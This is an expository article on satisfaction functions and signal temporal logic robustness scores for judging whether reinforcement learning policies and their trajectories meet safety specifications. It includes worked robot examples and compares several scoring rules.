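# Satisfaction functions for scoring reinforcement learning trajectories against safety specifications

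## Policies, trajectories and safety specifications

A satisfaction function assigns a number to the state of a system, and the number is non-negative exactly when the state meets a given safety requirement. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how to control a robot, a vehicle or a simulated machine, such functions can be used to calculate whether a run stayed safe. The values of the states in a run determine a value for the run, and the values of all possible runs determine one for the controller. Computer scientists at the University of Konstanz introduced the term while working on repairing unsafe neural networks. Most of the theory comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, where the same idea is called robustness.

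### How a policy produces a trajectory

Reinforcement learning treats control as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step t, the agent observes the current state sₜ (for a delivery robot, its position and speed and the positions of nearby people) and takes an action aₜ, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which is high when the agent does well. The policy π is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network.

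One run of the policy from a starting state s₀ produces a trajectory, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a sequence of states and actions of a given length. Other authors call it a rollout or a trace. Whoever states the problem must choose the set S₀ of allowed starting states.

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, consider only deterministic transitions, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If the policy is also deterministic, each starting state has exactly one trajectory. With gusts of wind or sensor noise, the same starting state can lead to many trajectories, some more likely than others.

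Training aims at reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the agent's goal is to choose the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. "Expected" means averaged over starting states and any randomness in the environment.

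### Why a high reward does not show that a policy is safe

A policy can earn an excellent average reward even if a few of its runs fail badly. CartPole, a standard test problem, is a good example because its reward fully covers the safety constraint. The policy moves a cart back and forth to balance a pole, and it earns reward for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the permitted area. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained decision-tree policies, picked six that averaged at least 490 out of a possible 500 over 30 test runs, and tried to prove each of them safe for 200 steps. They could not do so for any of the six, and for one policy the proof reached only 27 steps.

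A policy can be safe even when the proof fails, because the proof method works with sets of states slightly larger than those the policy actually reaches. For two of the six policies, however, König and colleagues found actual runs that broke the constraint before step 200. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test on 1,000 random starts has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure, and failures this rare barely change the average return.

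In other problems the reward omits the constraint, so it carries even less information about safety. For this reason, the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) measures reward and safety cost separately. It also includes PPO, a common training algorithm that optimizes only reward, to indicate what return is achievable when safety is ignored. Developers can add a cost limit to the training problem, but the usual limit applies to the expected total cost, which is an average over trajectories. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a limit gives no guarantee for individual trajectories.

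Checking a policy's decisions one at a time is not enough to establish safety, because its actions determine which states it meets next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that small errors can compound over a long run even where the policy is robust at each step. The safety requirement therefore has to apply to whole trajectories.

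### Safety specifications

The simplest safety specification is a set C of safe states. A trajectory is safe if every one of its states lies in C, and a policy is safe over a horizon of n steps if

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t from 0 to n: sₜ ∈ C.

A state can lie in C even when a future violation is unavoidable. For example, a pole may be nearly upright but tipping so fast that the cart cannot keep it within its limits. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, where the constraints currently hold, from a smaller "feasible set" of states from which a given policy keeps satisfying them. The specification alone determines the safe set, but the feasible set also depends on the policy.

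Many requirements do not fit into a set of states. "Reach the charging dock within 100 steps" is about the run as a whole, and no single state along the way breaks it. For such cases researchers turn to signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced. Its building blocks are comparisons of a measured quantity with a threshold, such as "the distance d to the nearest person is at least half a metre". The ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) join them, and three further operators deal with time:

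- "Always", written □. The formula □ (d ≥ 0.5) requires the robot to keep half a metre away from people at every step.
- "Eventually", written ◇. The formula ◇[a,b] (g ≤ 0.2), where g is the distance to the dock, requires the robot to come within 20 centimetres of the dock at some step between a and b. With a = 0 and b = 100 it expresses the deadline above.
- "Until", written U. The formula (v ≤ 1) U[a,b] (x ≥ 30) requires the speed v to stay at or below one metre per second until the robot has passed the 30-metre mark, and requires it to pass that mark between steps a and b.

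Any of the three temporal operators can have a time window. *STLCG++* (2025), a software approach to STL for robotics, measures windows in time steps and applies an operator without a window to the whole signal. "Always φ" means the same as "not eventually not φ", so "always" needs no separate definition. Formulas can also be nested, so an engineer can require that whenever the robot's battery runs low, it reaches the dock within the next 50 steps. The requirement that the state s always stay in a safe set C is the special case □ (s ∈ C).

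### What a satisfaction function is

Boetius and Leue define the central notion in one line. A function c from states to real numbers is a satisfaction function of the set C if, for every state s,

c(s) ≥ 0 if and only if s ∈ C.

For the robot that has to keep half a metre away from people, a suitable function is c(s) = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest person. The robot scores 1.4 at 1.9 metres and −0.3 at 0.2 metres. When the safe set combines several conditions, the score is the smallest of their margins, because the smallest is non-negative only if all of them are.

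The definition fixes only the sign of the score, so a function that returns +1 for every safe state and −1 for every unsafe one satisfies it. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses the STL equivalent, a "characteristic function", and contrasts it with robustness, which measures how much a signal satisfies or violates the requirement. A ±1 score always classifies states correctly, but it gives the same value to a robot that exceeds the required half-metre distance from people by a centimetre and a robot ten metres from anyone.

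Even a graded score has a meaningful size only if someone designed it to have one. Suppose the pole in CartPole may lean at most 12 degrees and the cart may stray at most 2.4 metres from the centre. If the pole leans 10 degrees and the cart is one metre out, the margins are 2 (degrees) and 1.4 (metres), and the score is the smaller of the two, 1.4. If the angle is measured in radians instead, its margin is about 0.035, which becomes the score. The state and the sign of the score are unchanged, but the score has fallen by a factor of 40 and now depends on the pole's angle instead of the cart's position.

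Papers differ in how they treat a score of zero and in which sign indicates satisfaction. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) counts a robustness of exactly zero as satisfied, as the definition above does. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) uses strict inequalities, so a positive score implies satisfaction and zero is a borderline case. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning* reverses the sign, so a constraint holds when its constraint function is at or below zero.

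### From network outputs to states

The term was first used more narrowly. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) used it for scoring a neural network's outputs for a single input, with no notion of time. Its running example was ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks. Each network takes five numbers about the relative position and speed of two aircraft and returns one value for each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest value. One safety property is that when an intruder is far away and much slower, the value y₁ for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. The satisfaction function is 1500 − y₁. Another property is that y₁ must not be the highest of the five values, which would make "clear of conflict" the least recommended advice. This is an "or" condition, since at least one of the other values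 must be as high as y₁, so the function is the largest of the other four values, minus y₁.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues defined SpecRepair's satisfaction function by writing each elementary constraint as a quantity that should be non-negative, then taking the minimum where the specification has "and" and the maximum where it has "or". They proved that the network violates a property exactly when the function is negative for some permitted input, which let them search for unsafe inputs with a standard optimisation program.

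Two years later, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, dropped the earlier construction and required only that a satisfaction function be non-negative if and only if the output is permitted. Boetius and Leue applied this definition to reinforcement learning in 2024, with states in place of outputs. They treated the "robustness measure" from Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) as an alternative that serves the same purpose. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) still follows the older usage, in which a satisfaction function takes both a network's input and its output.

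Specifications over states are harder to check than specifications over outputs, although their definitions are nearly identical. Checking an ACAS Xu output only requires comparing five numbers. Whether a steering command is safe depends on what the environment does afterwards, so checking it means simulating the rest of the run, which takes a lot of computation. Boetius and Leue proposed training a second model, called a safety critic, to predict the result. Their paper gives definitions and an algorithm but leaves the experiments to future work.

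### The score of a trajectory and the score of a policy

Under the requirement "always stay safe", the score of a trajectory is the lowest score of any state in it:

V(s₀) = min { c(s₀), c(s₁), …, c(sₙ) }.

If this minimum is non-negative, every c(sₜ) is non-negative and every state lies in C. If it is negative, at least one state lies outside C. Suppose the delivery robot passes people at 1.9, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.4 metres in four successive steps. The scores are 1.4, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.9, so the trajectory scores −0.3. An average would be the wrong choice here because the good steps would offset the bad one, giving a score of 0.65. Requirements with "eventually" call for a maximum over time instead, since one good step is enough to satisfy them.

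A longer run can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a safety claim has to specify the horizon. König and colleagues examined six CartPole policies, all of which are provably safe for 10 steps, the length that earlier work on such policies had checked.

The second step goes from one run to all of them. The score of a policy is the lowest trajectory score over all allowed starting states:

V*(π) = min over all s₀ in S₀ of V(s₀).

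The policy is safe exactly when V*(π) ≥ 0. Boetius, Leue and Sutter had stated the corresponding result for single networks, with inputs in place of starting states. When S₀ is infinite, as it is for any continuous range of positions, there may be no worst starting state, only a lower limit that the scores approach. The equivalence still holds, because if no trajectory scores below zero, the limit can't be below zero either. If the environment involves chance, the minimum must also be taken over the possible disturbances, or safety must be defined in terms of probability.

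### Counterexamples, falsifiers and verifiers

A counterexample is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state, so its trajectory has a negative score. Boetius and Leue classify procedures that look for counterexamples by two properties. A procedure is sound if every counterexample it reports is genuine, and complete if it terminates and reports one for every unsafe policy. A verifier is both sound and complete, so a policy is safe if a verifier returns no counterexample. A falsifier is sound but need not be complete, so the policy may still be unsafe when a falsifier returns no counterexample. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) also stress this limitation in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

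Other writers use "sound" differently, to describe a tool whose "safe" verdicts can be trusted. The proof method of König and colleagues is sound in that sense, because it gives a "safe" verdict only when it has proved safety, but not in Boetius and Leue's sense, because some of its counterexamples may be false alarms.

These procedures all give information about V*(π), the policy's lowest score, but in different amounts. Simulating a single run gives an upper bound, since the lowest score cannot exceed an observed one. A falsifier searches for lower-scoring runs to reduce this bound. If the bound becomes negative, the policy is unsafe. If it stays positive, the policy may still be unsafe, however long the search has run. A proof of safety shows that the lowest score cannot fall below zero, but it need not give the score itself. Boetius, Leue and Sutter distinguish early-exit verifiers, which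 stop at the first counterexample, from optimal verifiers, which continue until they find the worst one.

Random sampling instead measures the share of starting states with a negative score. By that measure, the CartPole policy with 12 failures in 100 million is about 99.99999 per cent safe, even though its lowest score is below zero.

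## What a score proves about one trajectory

Signal temporal logic assigns each run a robustness score, which shows whether the run satisfies the specification and gives a distance. Every run that stays within that distance of the observed run has the same result.

### The robustness recursion

An STL formula combines elementary conditions, and its score combines their margins. The calculation starts with the margins at each step and works outwards through the formula, one operator at a time. Donzé and Maler call the result "space robustness". If ρ(φ, t) stands for the score of formula φ at step t, the rules are:

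- Elementary condition h(s) ≥ 0: the score is the margin h(sₜ).
- "Not": ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- "And": ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min { ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) }.
- "Or": ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = max { ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) }.
- "Always": ρ(□[a,b] φ, t) is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all steps t′ from t + a to t + b.
- "Eventually": ρ(◇[a,b] φ, t) is the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same steps.
- "Until": ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) is the maximum, over all steps t′ from t + a to t + b, of min { ρ(ψ, t′), the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to but excluding t′ }.

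The score of the whole run is ρ(φ, 0). If each elementary condition contributes +1 or −1 instead of its margin, the same rules give the ordinary true-or-false result.

The rule for "until" is the only one that nests a minimum inside a maximum. For example, (v ≤ 1) U[0,3] (x ≥ 30) requires a robot to drive at no more than one metre per second until it reaches the 30-metre mark. At four successive seconds its speed is 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 metres per second, and its position is 28.9, 29.6, 30.4 and 31.4 metres. At steps 0 and 1 it has not reached the mark, so both give negative values. At step 2 the position margin is 0.4 and the earlier speed margins are 0.2 and 0.3, so the minimum is 0.2. At step 3 the position margin is 1.4, but the lowest earlier speed margin is 0.1, so the minimum is 0.1. The score is the largest of the four values, 0.2. The robot's speeding at step 3 does not lower the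 score because it has already passed the mark.

Definitions differ on whether the first condition must still hold when the second becomes true. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) requires that it does. Under this rule, the speed margin of 0.1 at step 2 also counts, so the score of the same run falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

### Two runs of a robot

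Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle and must at some step come within 0.3 metres of a charger. With d as the distance to the obstacle and g as the distance to the charger, the formula is □ (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ ◇ (g ≤ 0.3). Two runs have the following obstacle distances, in metres:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
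| Run A, margin | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Run B, distance | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Run B, margin | 2.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

In both runs the robot's closest approach to the charger is 0.05 metres, so the "eventually" part scores 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. The "always" part scores 0.1 for run A and −0.1 for run B. The "and" takes the smaller number in each case:

A: min { 0.1, 0.25 } = 0.1

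B: min { −0.1, 0.25 } = −0.1

Run A meets the specification and run B breaks it, even though the robot reaches the charger in both.

### The distance to the opposite verdict

Fainekos and Pappas (2009) worked out a geometric meaning for the size of the score in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They used metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL in which each elementary condition is a set of allowed values and its margin is the distance to the edge of that set. They defined the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment. A signal's "robustness degree" is its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it does not.

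The degree is usually too expensive to compute. For a run with finitely many steps, one could list every combination of true and false conditions, keep those that satisfy the formula and measure the distance to each. Two conditions over five steps give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but over 200 steps they give about 10¹²⁰. The recursion avoids this list. Fainekos and Pappas proved that its result never overstates the degree:

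|score| ≤ |robustness degree|

So if a run's score is not zero, every signal that stays closer to the run than the absolute value of the score gets the same verdict. In run A, wind could push the robot off its path by less than 10 centimetres at each step, in any direction, and the run would still meet the specification. In run B, shifts of less than 10 centimetres would not repair the violation.

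The proof works through the formula one operator at a time. For a single condition at a single step, the score is by definition the distance to the edge of the allowed set, so it equals the degree. "Not" swaps the satisfying and violating signals and flips the sign.

When a run satisfies both parts of an "and" formula, a signal that breaks either part violates the whole formula. The distance from the run to the nearest violation is therefore exactly the smaller of the distances to the nearest violation of each part. A signal violates an "or" formula only if it breaks both parts, so it must be at least as far from the run as the nearest violation of each part. The larger of those two distances is therefore a lower bound, but the true distance may be greater.

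"Always" acts like a long "and" over time steps, "eventually" acts like a long "or", and "until" combines the two. When a run violates the formula, "and" and "or" swap roles, because repairing an "and" means repairing every broken part at once.

Fainekos and Pappas showed that the score equals the degree when the run satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", with "not" appearing only directly in front of elementary conditions. The basic safety requirement, to stay in a safe set at every step, is such a formula. So if the margins are distances, a safe run's score is exactly how large a disturbance the run can withstand without violating the requirement.

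With "or", the gap between the score and the degree can be infinite. Let p be the condition x ≥ 5. Every signal satisfies the formula "p or not p", so its degree is infinite. But its score is max { x − 5, 5 − x }, which is zero when x = 5. Judging by the score alone, the requirement then seems close to failing, even though no signal can violate it.

Fainekos and Pappas also give a milder case. A signal stays at 0, and the requirement is that it always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the intervals cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by 2 before breaking the requirement. But the score is only 1, because each interval on its own leaves a margin of 1. Writing the same requirement as a single interval from −2 to 2 gives a score of 2. Rewriting a formula may therefore raise a low positive score without any change to the run.

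The theorem applies to runs that stay near the observed one, and a run that starts nearby may not stay nearby. For example, a policy can steer left of an obstacle from one starting state and right of it from another a centimetre away. Fainekos and Pappas point out that extending the guarantee to nearby starting states requires a bound δ on how far runs from those states can drift apart. If the score of one run exceeds δ, all the neighbouring runs meet the specification too.

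The tolerance also applies only to changes in value at fixed times. Donzé and Maler compare signals that must become positive within a time window. A signal with a broad peak early in the window and one with an equally high but narrow peak just before the deadline have the same score, yet a slight delay makes the second one fail. The theorem does not cover this case, because the delay changes the signal's value at some moments by more than the score. Donzé and Maler define separate time-based scores to measure tolerance to delay.

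### Conditions that do not measure a distance

In STL, the margin can be any function of the state, and its size need not be a distance. Donzé and Maler therefore state their version of the guarantee in terms of the margins. If a run scores r, the verdict stays the same as long as every margin changes by less than r at every moment. Working out how far the state can move without changing the verdict also requires knowing how quickly the margins change with the state.

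Suppose a rule limits a robot's braking distance to 2 metres, and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its braking distance at speed v is v²/2, so the margin is 2 − v²/2, and the robot satisfies the rule at speeds up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre per second the margin is 1.5. Someone who took this number as a tolerance in speed would conclude that the robot could safely go up to 2.5 metres per second, where its braking distance is more than 3 metres.

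Dividing the margin by its Lipschitz constant corrects this. The constant is a number L such that the margin never changes by more than L times the change in the state. If the robot's top speed is 3 metres per second, L is 3 for this condition, because the braking distance grows by at most 3 metres for each additional metre per second. The tolerance is then 1.5/3 = 0.5 metres per second, which is valid but only half the true one, because L describes the steepest part of the curve and the robot is on a flatter part. Distance to an obstacle has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the robot's position, so runs A and B needed no correction.

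Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, prove the corresponding result for whole formulas. If two signals never differ by more than ε, their scores differ by at most L·ε. L is the largest constant among the formula's elementary conditions, regardless of how many operators the formula has, because taking a minimum or maximum never enlarges a difference. Their proof leaves out the "until" operator, but *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) includes it.

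Dividing each margin by its own constant before applying the recursion is better than dividing the final score by the largest constant. Suppose a robot must satisfy the braking rule and keep its distance from an obstacle, with an obstacle margin of 0.6. If changes of one metre and one metre per second count as equally large, dividing first gives a tolerance of min { 0.6/1, 1.5/3 } = 0.5. Dividing at the end gives min { 0.6, 1.5 }/3 = 0.2, which is also valid but less than half as large.

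When disturbances are random, the same bound limits how much a satisfaction rate can shift. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) compares two random processes, such as a simulated robot and a real one in the same gusts of wind. For any ε, their satisfaction rates differ by at most the probability that the simulated run's score lies within L·ε of zero plus the probability that the two robots drift more than ε apart. If 2 per cent of simulated runs score that close to zero and 1 per cent of the pairs drift too far apart, the rates differ by at most 3 percentage points. A simulation in which many runs barely pass is therefore weak evidence about the real robot, even if every run passes.

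### A score of exactly zero

A positive score proves that the run satisfies the formula, a negative score proves that it does not, and a score of zero proves neither. In Renganathan's example, x is exactly 5, so the condition x ≥ 5 is true and its negation x < 5 is false, but both score 0. Fainekos and Pappas trace the problem to the use of distance, because a point on the edge of a set is at distance zero from the edge whether or not the set includes that point.

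A satisfaction function must be non-negative exactly when the requirement holds. STL scores meet that definition for runs with finitely many steps if the formula contains no "not" and every elementary condition has the form h(s) ≥ 0. If the formula contains "not", the score can be zero even when the requirement is violated. Donzé and Maler count zero as positive and state that the sign of the score then always matches the verdict, but x < 5 is an exception at x = 5, where the condition is false and its score is zero.

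An engineer can avoid the ambiguity by accepting only runs that score above a small positive threshold. The threshold also allows for rounding errors, but two larger sources of error determine how high it should be.

### What happens between samples

A simulator or sensor records the state only at certain moments. A robot could pass too close to an obstacle after one sample and be back at a safe distance by the next.

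A limit on how fast the distance can change also limits the size of such a dip. Suppose the distance changes by at most 1 metre per second and a sensor samples it every 0.1 seconds. To dip below two equal samples, the distance has to fall and then recover within 0.1 seconds. It can fall for at most half that time, so it drops by at most 0.05 metres. If the samples differ, part of the time goes on covering the difference between them, and the dip below the lower one is smaller. In general, with samples d₁ and d₂, a maximum rate L and a time step Δ, the lowest possible value in between is

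(d₁ + d₂ − L·Δ) / 2.

A run that scores above 0.05 on "always keep 0.5 metres away" is therefore safe between the samples as well.

Run A's positive score of 0.1 shows that the robot kept its distance at the five sampled moments, but not that it did so between them. Its samples must be much further apart, because the distance falls by 1.2 metres between steps 0 and 1, which takes at least 1.2 seconds at 1 metre per second. If the steps are 1.2 seconds long, the robot could have come within (0.9 + 0.6 − 1.2)/2 = 0.15 metres of the obstacle between steps 2 and 3. Extending the claim to the whole run would require sampling it more often.

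Fainekos and Pappas proved a more general result that covers nested formulas and deadlines. If samples come at regular intervals and every time window in the formula begins and ends on a sample, the score of the continuous signal differs from the sampled score by at most E, the most the signal can change in one full step. In the robot example, E is 0.1 metres, twice what the half-step argument requires for a simple "always". In one of their examples, a feedback control system sampled every 0.01 seconds had a sampled score of 0.2379 and an E of 0.0485, so the score of the continuous signal had to lie between 0.1894 and 0.2864.

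When a formula's windows do not line up with the samples, the formula is first made stricter by shortening the windows of "eventually" and "until" by one step at each end and lengthening those of "always". If the stricter formula scores above E, the continuous signal satisfies the original one. One test used the signal sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 time units. Its rate of change never exceeds 3, so E is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The formula required that whenever the signal rises to 1.5 or more during a set period, it must fall to −1 or less between π and 2π time units later. The stricter formula scored 0.7428, which is above E, so the continuous signal satisfies the original formula. A score of 0.5 would have been inconclusive, and the test would have needed a shorter time step.

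Sparse sampling can also make a requirement trivially true. If no sample falls between times 1 and 2, every sampled run satisfies "always between times 1 and 2, p", because there is no step at which p could fail. Fainekos and Pappas rule this out by requiring, among other things, a time step shorter than a third of the shortest window. The problem also arises in practice. Some results in a competition for search tools failed validation because of discrete time.

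### Errors in measuring the state

The scores so far assume that the recorded state is the true one. If a distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.03 metres, each distance margin can be wrong by up to 0.03, and so can the score. If the distance can also dip by up to 0.05 metres between samples, the two allowances add up, and a run has to score above 0.08 on the obstacle requirement to guarantee that the robot kept its distance.

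Subtracting the largest possible error is always safe, but it can be far too cautious when a condition combines several measurements. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a warehouse robot that works out its position by adding up the distances it has driven. Following the measurement standard ISO 5725, the paper splits the error into an unknown offset that is the same for every measurement and noise that varies from one measurement to the next. In its example, the offset is at most 0.9 and the noise at most 0.1.

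If this robot drives out along a rail and back again, the offset is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the noise remains, which leaves the final position uncertain by 0.2. Ordinary interval arithmetic, which keeps a lowest and a highest value for each quantity, gives an uncertainty of 2.0 because it doesn't track that the two measurements share the same offset. Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid this overestimate by carrying the unknown errors through the calculation as symbols, so that equal terms can cancel.

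A shared offset can also reveal violations that checking each moment separately would miss. In one example run, the robot came close to the edge of its permitted area twice. Each measurement alone was compatible with a safe position, but the first position was safe only if the offset was positive, and the second only if it was not. No single offset made both positions safe, so the robot must have left the area at least once.

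Monitors that work directly with the robustness score do not fully use such information. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) notes that methods guaranteed to reach a verdict whenever the measurements determine one are recent. The first assumed an independent error in each measurement, and a later one added the constant offset.

### The moment that sets the score

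Minimum and maximum each return one of their inputs, so a run's score comes from one margin at one step. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call that step the critical time. It is step 3 in run A, where the robot was 0.6 metres from the obstacle, and step 2 in run B, where it was 0.4 metres away. Moving the obstacle a metre further off at step 0 would not change either score. Averaged and smoothed scores depend on many steps.

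A program can compute the critical time alongside the score, using the same recursion:

- For an elementary condition at step t, the critical time is t.
- "Not" leaves it unchanged.
- "And" takes it from the part with the lower score, and "or" from the part with the higher one.
- "Always" finds the step at which the inner formula scores lowest and takes the inner formula's critical time at that step. "Eventually" does the same with the highest score.
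- "Until" first finds the best moment for the second condition to come true, then the worst moment for the first condition before it, and follows whichever of the two has the lower score.

If several steps tie, the software that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues wrote takes the earliest.

When operators are nested, it is easy to stop tracing the score before reaching the moment that determines it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the formula □[0,10] ◇[1,3] (x ≥ 0), which requires that, for every moment in the first ten seconds, x is non-negative at some point one to three seconds later. In their example, the "eventually" part scores lowest at 2 seconds. That score depends only on x between 3 and 5 seconds, and x is highest in that window at 3 seconds, so the critical time is 3 seconds. When they lowered x slightly at that point, the score of the whole formula fell from 0.6 to 0.54.

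The critical time is when the margin was decisive, but the mistake that led to it may have come earlier. In run B, the robot was too close to the obstacle at step 2, but it had moved 1.8 metres towards the obstacle between steps 0 and 1. By step 2, it may have been too late to turn away. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe finding the inputs responsible for a failure as a separate and harder problem.

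## How scoring rules differ on the same trajectories

The standard score comes from one moment, so two runs can score the same even if they differ at every other moment. Suppose that in run C the robot stays 0.6 metres from the obstacle for all five steps. Its margin under "always keep half a metre away" is 0.1 throughout, so it scores 0.1. Run A has the same lowest margin and also scores 0.1, although the robot came that close only once and was otherwise 0.9 to 3 metres away. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem, and other authors call it masking.

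A plain average of the margins does separate A from C, with 1.04 for run A, 0.92 for run B and 0.1 for run C. But it ranks B far above C, even though B breaks the rule and C does not. Moving the pass mark would not help, because any mark low enough to accept C also accepts B.

### Averages that keep the right sign

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, designed an average that avoids this error. They wanted a score that rewards a controller for meeting a requirement at more time steps and by larger margins. Their AGM robustness first rescales every signal to lie between −1 and 1 and halves the resulting margins. For an "and" or an "always" with N margins m₁, …, m_N, it then uses one of two formulas:

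- If all the margins are positive, the score is [(1 + m₁) × … × (1 + m_N)]^(1/N) − 1.
- Otherwise, the score is the sum of the negative margins divided by N.

The rules are reversed for "or" and "eventually". If at least one margin is positive, the score is the sum of the positive margins divided by N. Otherwise, the score is 1 − [(1 − m₁) × … × (1 − m_N)]^(1/N).

If distances range from 0 to 5 metres, rescaling divides each margin by 5. Run A then scores 0.197, run C 0.020 and run B −0.004. Mehdipour and colleagues proved that AGM robustness always has the same sign as the standard score, so it is sound.

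Two sound scores can still rank safe runs in opposite orders. If the robot stays 0.7 metres from the obstacle throughout, the minimum is 0.2, which is better than run A's, but the AGM score is 0.04, which is much worse than run A's.

Which ranking is more useful depends on the disturbances. If wind can push the robot 20 centimetres towards the obstacle at any step, both A and C can fail. If a single such gust hits at a random step, A fails one time in five and C fails every time. Unlike the minimum, AGM robustness reflects this difference.

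In exchange, the AGM score no longer measures a guaranteed tolerance. Run A's 0.197 corresponds to almost a metre, but a shift of just over 10 centimetres at step 3 breaks the requirement. The score also jumps at the boundary. If the robot in run A had passed the obstacle at slightly more than 0.5 metres, it would have scored about 0.19, but at slightly less it would have scored just below zero.

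### Smooth minimum and maximum

Many optimisation methods use derivatives to work out how to change a controller's actions. The minimum has no derivative where two margins tie for lowest, and elsewhere its derivative depends on one step only. A common replacement is the log-sum-exp formula, or smooth minimum:

−(1/k) log [exp(−k·m₁) + … + exp(−k·m_N)]

A larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. With k = 10, run A scores 0.095 and run B scores −0.101, both close to their exact scores. Run C scores −0.061, although it is safe. The error is largest when all the margins are equal, where it is log(N)/k, or 0.16 for five steps with k = 10.

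The smooth minimum is never higher than the true minimum, so a positive value still proves that every margin is positive. The smooth maximum is never lower than the true maximum, so it can be positive even when every margin is negative. For example, if the robot has to come within 0.3 metres of its charger but waits 0.4 metres away for five steps, every margin is −0.1, yet the smooth maximum with k = 10 is +0.061. A formula that uses both "always" and "eventually" can therefore score positive when it is violated or negative when it is satisfied, so the score is not sound.

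Raising k reduces the error. Run C gets a positive score once k exceeds 16, but if the robot kept the same distance for 200 steps, k would have to exceed 53. A large k also brings back the abrupt changes in the derivative that smoothing was meant to remove. *STLCG++* describes a common compromise in deep learning of raising k during training, so that the score is most accurate towards the end. *GradSTL* (2025) includes a computer-checked proof that its smooth maximum approaches the exact one as the smoothing goes to zero, but any fixed amount of smoothing leaves an error.

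Another remedy is to subtract the largest possible error, log(N)/k, from every smooth maximum, so that the score never exceeds the exact one. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, call the result the "sound" log-sum-exp, meaning only that a non-negative score proves the run meets the specification. A run that meets it can still score below zero, as run C does at −0.061.

### Adding up margins over time

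Cumulative scores add up margins over time instead of picking one, so a robot that stays at its charger for longer scores higher. *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic* (Jeannin, Chen and colleagues) describes a version from 2019 that keeps separate totals for positive and negative margins. Suppose the robot's charger margins are −1.0, −0.5, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. It reached the charger at the third step, so it met the "eventually" requirement and its score should be positive. The positive total is 0.2, but adding the negative total of −2.7 gives −2.5, which has the wrong sign.

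Jeannin and colleagues list conditions that guarantee such a combined score is sound. For "eventually", the positive part may be a sum, because a sum of non-negative numbers is positive only if at least one of them is. The negative part must be zero unless every step fails, so it cannot be a sum, because a single failed step would make the sum negative.

If the time spent at the charger matters for safety or for the task, an engineer can include it in the requirement. Ordinary STL cannot express the total time a condition holds within a period, so *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the language to include it. The verdict then depends on that total, whichever score the engineer uses.

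Sums can also be faster to compute. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with parties who compute a score together without revealing their data to one another. Under its encryption methods, minimum and maximum operations are the main bottleneck and additions add no overhead, so one variant replaces some of the minimums and maximums with additions.

### Measuring tolerance to delay

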